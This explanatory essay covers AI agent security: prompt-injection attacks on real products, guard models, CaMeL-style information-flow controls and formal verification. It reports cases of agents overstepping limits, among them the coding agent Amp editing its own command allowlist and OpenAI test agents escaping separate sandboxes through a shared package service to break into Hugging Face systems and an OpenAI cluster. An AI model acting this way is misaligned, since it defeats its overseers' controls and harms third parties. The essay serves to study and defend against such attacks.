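OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, likewise limits outgoing requests. OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode reduces functionality somewhat and isn't meant for everyone.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends splitting the work into separate sessions. One session examines the private code and lists the information it needs. A second searches the web without access to the code, and a third applies the answer. A person reads the notes between sessions. This lets the owner keep all the tools, but the notes from the web search are still outside text, so security depends heavily on that person noticing anything odd.

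### Guards that can fail

Banning an agent from sending messages blocks useful messages along with harmful ones. Developers can instead use a second model as a guard to judge each action in context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other organisations, argues against depending on such a guard. It treats the agent's model as untrusted and recommends enforcing security rules outside that model.

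The paper examines eleven attacks on real products and matches each one to established security principles. Its summary classes all eleven as failures to control where information flows, and says that in at least six the agent had more access than its task needed. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, stored text from an untrusted source, and the app then leaked the user's later conversations. The coding agent Amp could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had exempted a simple network test that could also send data out. Amp and Claude Code both had permission systems, and a single overlooked connection defeated each one. Because the researchers chose the cases, the sample can't show how common each kind of failure is.

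A conventional guard is a program that compares each requested action with written rules. Engineers can inspect it and, in principle, prove that it meets a precise specification. A model that does the same job also belongs to the trusted part of the system, but nobody can specify exactly what it will allow. Its developers can offer at most a success rate, which is why the paper calls the trusted part probabilistic. Making the model's output deterministic would not solve the problem, because a slightly different input could still produce the wrong decision.

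An attacker can also write text that targets the guard. Suppose the agent's own model and the guard each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 5% do. Models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses, so the true figure could be closer to 5%.

Even so, a guard model can do better than a person. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a model screens Claude Code's actions, the default on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. This counts against the claim that an agent must be slow to be both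 smart and secure, because asking people took longer and caught fewer dangerous commands. The testers were probably less careful than the checkers Raghavan and Schneier had in mind, but they may be more like the checkers most companies have.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, also made 720 injection attempts against auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and the result covers only attacks like those tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

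Some security requirements are also hard to express as fixed rules. A rule can forbid an agent to write outside one folder, but "do not share sensitive data" is harder to make exact because what counts as sensitive depends on the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requirements into exact rules as an unsolved problem.

The software that confines an agent can also fail. OpenAI disclosed one such failure in 2026. During internal tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off, it ran agents in separate sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate a program. But all the agents could reach the same general-purpose service for downloading software packages, which connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents used the service to communicate with each other and get around network restrictions.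 They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

### Logic that code metrics miss

The usual complexity measures can miss the parts of an agent that need the closest review, because they cover only code and developers write much of an agent's logic in its prompt. The instruction "If the tests fail, propose a fix" is a branch, like an "if" statement in a program, but a tool that counts branches in code doesn't count it. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two components with almost the same amount of code. The one with far more logic in its prompt needed three times as many bug fixes.

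Xu and colleagues treat a prompt as a specification consisting of rules, constraints that always apply, and the circumstances on which the rules depend. They propose 41 new measures and add 11 traditional ones. The new measures include the number of prompt templates, the number of places where the code calls a model, and the share of a prompt's instructions that contain a condition. In one component, 7 of 26 instructions contained a condition (0.27).

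They tested all 52 measures on 118 components from 18 open-source projects. For each component, they recorded how many of its elements had needed repeated fixes, in how many months it had changed, and how many people had changed it. After they controlled for lines of code, only ten measures still correlated significantly with all three outcomes.

| Measure | Average correlation | After controlling for size |
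|---|---|---|
| Branches in the code | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Share of prompt instructions with a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Places where the code calls a model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Stored items related to memory or history | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The number of branches in code mostly reflected its length, a possibility that the Firefox and Linux study had left open. The number of tools had a correlation of only 0.01 after the adjustment, which is at least consistent with the 20-tool example. Prompts with more "must" and "never" instructions were associated with slightly less maintenance, so adding rules to a prompt doesn't necessarily make it harder to manage.

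However, none of the outcomes is a count of vulnerabilities, and developers may change a component often because it is popular. The researchers also tried the measures on 20 components from six other projects and reported that this confirmed the results for the best two, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.40. With only 20 components, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to pass the main study's significance test, so the confirmation is weak.

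### An honest file and an unclaimed name

Measuring an agent's code and prompts would also miss risks in files that other people maintain. Many websites now publish a plain-text guide for AI systems called llms.txt. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, about 2% of those scanned, a file pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered these names and supplied code under them.

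The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

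TechRadar (2026), in *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, called this a new kind of "squatting" risk. A company's own documentation can send the agent to a name that a stranger later claims, so nobody has to plant a malicious instruction. Human programmers also copy installation commands from documentation without checking them. The scan can't show how often agents make this mistake, because the researchers had no count of the agents that read such a file and installed nothing. Earlier in August, Willison had said that auto mode might not catch a malicious package in a project's instructions.

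### Assuming the first injection works

Even if nobody can block every prompt injection, designers can still limit the harm it causes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks to conventional malware and divides them into seven stages, from the arrival of the hostile text to the final theft or damage. It advises defenders to assume that the first stage will succeed and to stop the attack at a later one.

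A designer could, for instance, keep outside text from entering the agent's long-term memory, so that an attack can't survive into the next session. The designer could also build the agent without the ability to discover other connected services, take new orders from the internet or message everyone in an address book, and could require separate permission for payments and other serious actions.

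Restrictions on what the agent can do are likely to help against more attacks than measures that stop an attacker from exploring the system or controlling the attack remotely. In both demonstrations that Schneier and colleagues describe, the attack worked without either of those stages. The restrictions also need to work independently of the model, because if they are all instructions to the same model, one persuasive piece of text may defeat them all. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce them more reliably, as in a design called CaMeL, but that code then belongs to the trusted part of the system and has to be correct.

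## Designs that leave less to trust

Before adding code to restrain a general model, a designer can ask whether the task needs a general model. For traffic cameras, Schneier suggested a narrow licence-plate reader. Its only output is a short string of letters and digits, which ordinary software can check, though a strip of tape could still fool the reader. Schneier expected engineers to be tempted by the general model anyway, because large language models are "general-purpose hammers" and working out which specialised system suits a task takes time.

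The economics behind that temptation are older than language models. In *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, a post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Andrew Appel asks why something as simple as counting votes runs on so many layers of software. He found an answer in a 2018 talk by Thomas Dullien, then a security researcher at Google. For most of history, a complicated device cost more than a simple one. In computing, it is often cheaper to buy a complicated general-purpose device and make it imitate a simple one, because general-purpose chips are made in enormous numbers. Schneier (2022) agreed in *Security and Cheap Complexity*, giving the example of a refrigerator maker that once designed its own controller. It now buys a standard chip that comes with internet software, a microphone and a video port, and its engineers use those features because they are there.

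General language models are cheap because one company trains the model and rents it to millions of customers, while a dedicated licence-plate reader needs its own training data and someone to maintain it. A prompt that tells a general model to read only licence plates makes it act like a plate reader, but leaves all its other abilities in place for an attacker to reach.

A designer can also keep a general-purpose model but restrict what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several such restrictions to ten kinds of application. Under the strictest, the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so outside text cannot influence it. That would suit a program that changes phone settings, but an assistant that has to read email needs a more elaborate design.

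### CaMeL, step by step

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores each piece of outside text under a name such as $VAR1, and the privileged model sees only the names. It can have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1 and the controller display the summary, without reading either text. Willison called this solution "pretty bad" and worried in particular that the added complexity would lead developers to make mistakes, any one of which could let outside text through to the privileged model.

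Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich researchers found a further problem in the design. The privileged model may never read an email, but it may have to act on something the quarantined model found there, such as an address. Their system, CaMeL, adds a check on where such values came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees only that request and writes a short program:

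1. Fetch the latest email and store it as `email`.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in `email`, and store the answer as `address`.
3. Send the reminder to `address`.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Suppose the email contains hidden text that gives an attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may return that address, which will look valid. But the interpreter has recorded that `address` came from `email`, which an outsider could have written. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, which here allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is not on the user's list, the interpreter prompts the user before sending. The hidden text also can't add a step that deletes the inbox, because the program was complete before any model read the email.

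CaMeL has more parts than an ordinary agent, which may be a single model in a loop, but less of it has to work correctly for the security claim to hold. A count of components would therefore rank the two designs in the wrong order. An ordinary agent depends on the model that reads an email never mistaking it for a command, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model can make that mistake and still be unable to call a tool. The parts that must be trusted are the interpreter, the policies, the tools and the privileged model, which never reads outside text. A backdoor planted in the privileged model during training would still be a problem. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought CaMeL looked like an important advance.

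### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks to which researchers can add prompt injections. The latest version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

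Other teams have found that CaMeL completes far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when it wasn't under attack. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. With the policies off, CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other; with them on, it succeeded in 18 with each. Both teams were presenting rival systems, and their set-ups differed from the original, so these results don't refute the 77%, but they suggest that the score depends heavily on the chosen policies.

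Counting completed tasks may also be unfair to CaMeL. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that a careful owner of an unprotected agent would have to approve every important action by hand. They built an agent that plans around its security policies and can ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten actions. On AgentDojo, this design cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier one. Fewer requests should help, since few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command.

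CaMeL was not designed to stop every attack. Hidden text can still make a summary false. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, an attacker who replaces the bill gets paid. A policy can prevent this by forbidding the agent from acting on the file at all, but then legitimate bills go unpaid too. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which made Willison nervous after two decades of working on application security.

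The interpreter itself has flaws. In one example from Garby and colleagues, a program starts with a value called `rich` set to "true" and marked public, then changes it to "false" if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the value as secret, and the program can send an email that reveals the balance is high. An attacker can't directly dictate such a program, since the privileged model writes it from the user's request, but the example shows that even a small trusted component can have flaws.

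### Where two safe agents meet

Schneier's warning in 2000 that security often fails where two modules meet fits CaMeL well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinating agent got data about job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent, which was supposed to send it to a colleague. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated that text as untrusted. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

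The remedy was to give the agents separate channels for instructions and data, much as the telephone companies had done. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the separate channels. The unprotected rate differed widely between models. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's designers, said in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have got better at telling instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

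Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model plan for everything that might appear, from login pages to cookie notices. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add actions, but they could still steer the agent into a branch that suited them, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, and a plan with more branches gives them more to choose from.

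### Seventeen million lines and a small checker

Garby and colleagues responded to the holes in CaMeL by writing a new interpreter and proving mathematically that information can't leak through it in ways its rules forbid, apart from a few exceptions they spell out. A computer checked the proof. This method, called formal verification, aims to prove that a system meets a precise specification for every possible input, including those no tester would think of.

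A recent example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take about 197 days.

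A Lean proof breaks down into tiny steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step. It makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the steps, or whether anyone finds them illuminating. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the proof's code, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

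People still had to confirm that the theorem was the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), compared its statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined. Two independent tools showed that the statements matched. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Any one checker might have a bug, so several groups ran checkers written separately in different programming languages. Such checkers are less likely to make the same mistake than two language models trained on similar text.

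The proof is among the most complex that computers have checked, and mathematicians accept it because they need to trust so little of it. Proving software correct is harder, as the seL4 project found. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code are correct. That proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, including building tools. It holds only if the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

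Models may now be able to do much of that proving, but they can't so easily remove the other difficulty, the length of the specification. seL4's top-level specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, fits in a sentence, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for over a century. A software specification can leave out something important, and the proof can still succeed. Amazon keeps this manageable for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. As the Lean project's website explains, Amazon proves security properties of a model of Cedar and then tests the production code against the model. This takes less work than proving the production code correct, but the tests could miss a discrepancy.

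### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three components besides the AI: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI that controls the valves in a chemical plant, the world model would predict the pressure in each tank, and the specification would set a limit. The verifier would have to prove that the pressure never exceeds the limit, or has at most a tiny probability of doing so. The AI could be an enormous network that nobody understands, because people would need to trust only the other three components.

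Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification for an AI outside the chemical plant. Writing about AI systems in general, Schneier (2026) argues in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* that people always leave their goals underspecified and rely on others to understand the context. He describes a researcher who tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. If the specification had required that the sensors never register a collision, a verifier would have certified that robot.

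The world model has the same problem. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the most worrying threats involve more of the physical world than anyone can model accurately. A few equations may describe a tank well enough, but a model of how millions of people respond to an AI's advice would probably be harder to check than the AI, and would itself have to be trusted.

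The objection is much weaker for narrow tasks. "Never send money to an account that is not on this list" is a usable specification and would stop a good deal of theft. But "do not manipulate the user" has no agreed mathematical form, and proving that a system follows the transfer rule would not show that it avoided manipulating the user in the conversation that led to a transfer.

### When analysis gets cheap

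Schneier's 1999 claim that complexity defeats analysis assumed that human experts would do the analysis, which was slow and expensive. AI has made that assumption much weaker. HAWK, a quantum-resistant digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

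HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and the discovery did no harm because nobody had deployed the scheme. The case is awkward for the maxim because it shows that a small design can also be hard to analyze. A signature scheme is tiny compared with an operating system, and experts had studied this one closely, but they missed a flaw in the mathematics.

PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, has a much larger body of code. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *The Next Web* reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites for fear that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported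 successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier sees reasons for optimism. A defender who finds a flaw can fix it for good, and attackers must then find another. But many older devices have no one to update them, and large organisations delay updates in case they break something. He also expects people to have AI write programs on demand and often delete them after use. Attackers would rarely get a copy of such a program to study, though at the time he considered AI-written code "generally filled with vulnerabilities".

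Developers also cannot give only defenders the ability to find flaws, because a model that can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to exploit. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier compares the problem to medical training, since nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison.

Cheaper analysis may also help less than it seems to. Each new setting with two options doubles the number of configurations, so if someone checked them one by one, making each check a thousand times cheaper would let the same budget cover only about ten more settings. Models can do better by reading the code and working out which settings affect each other. But they also write much of the code that needs checking. If analysis becomes ten times cheaper while AI produces twenty times as much code, checking all of it will cost twice as much.
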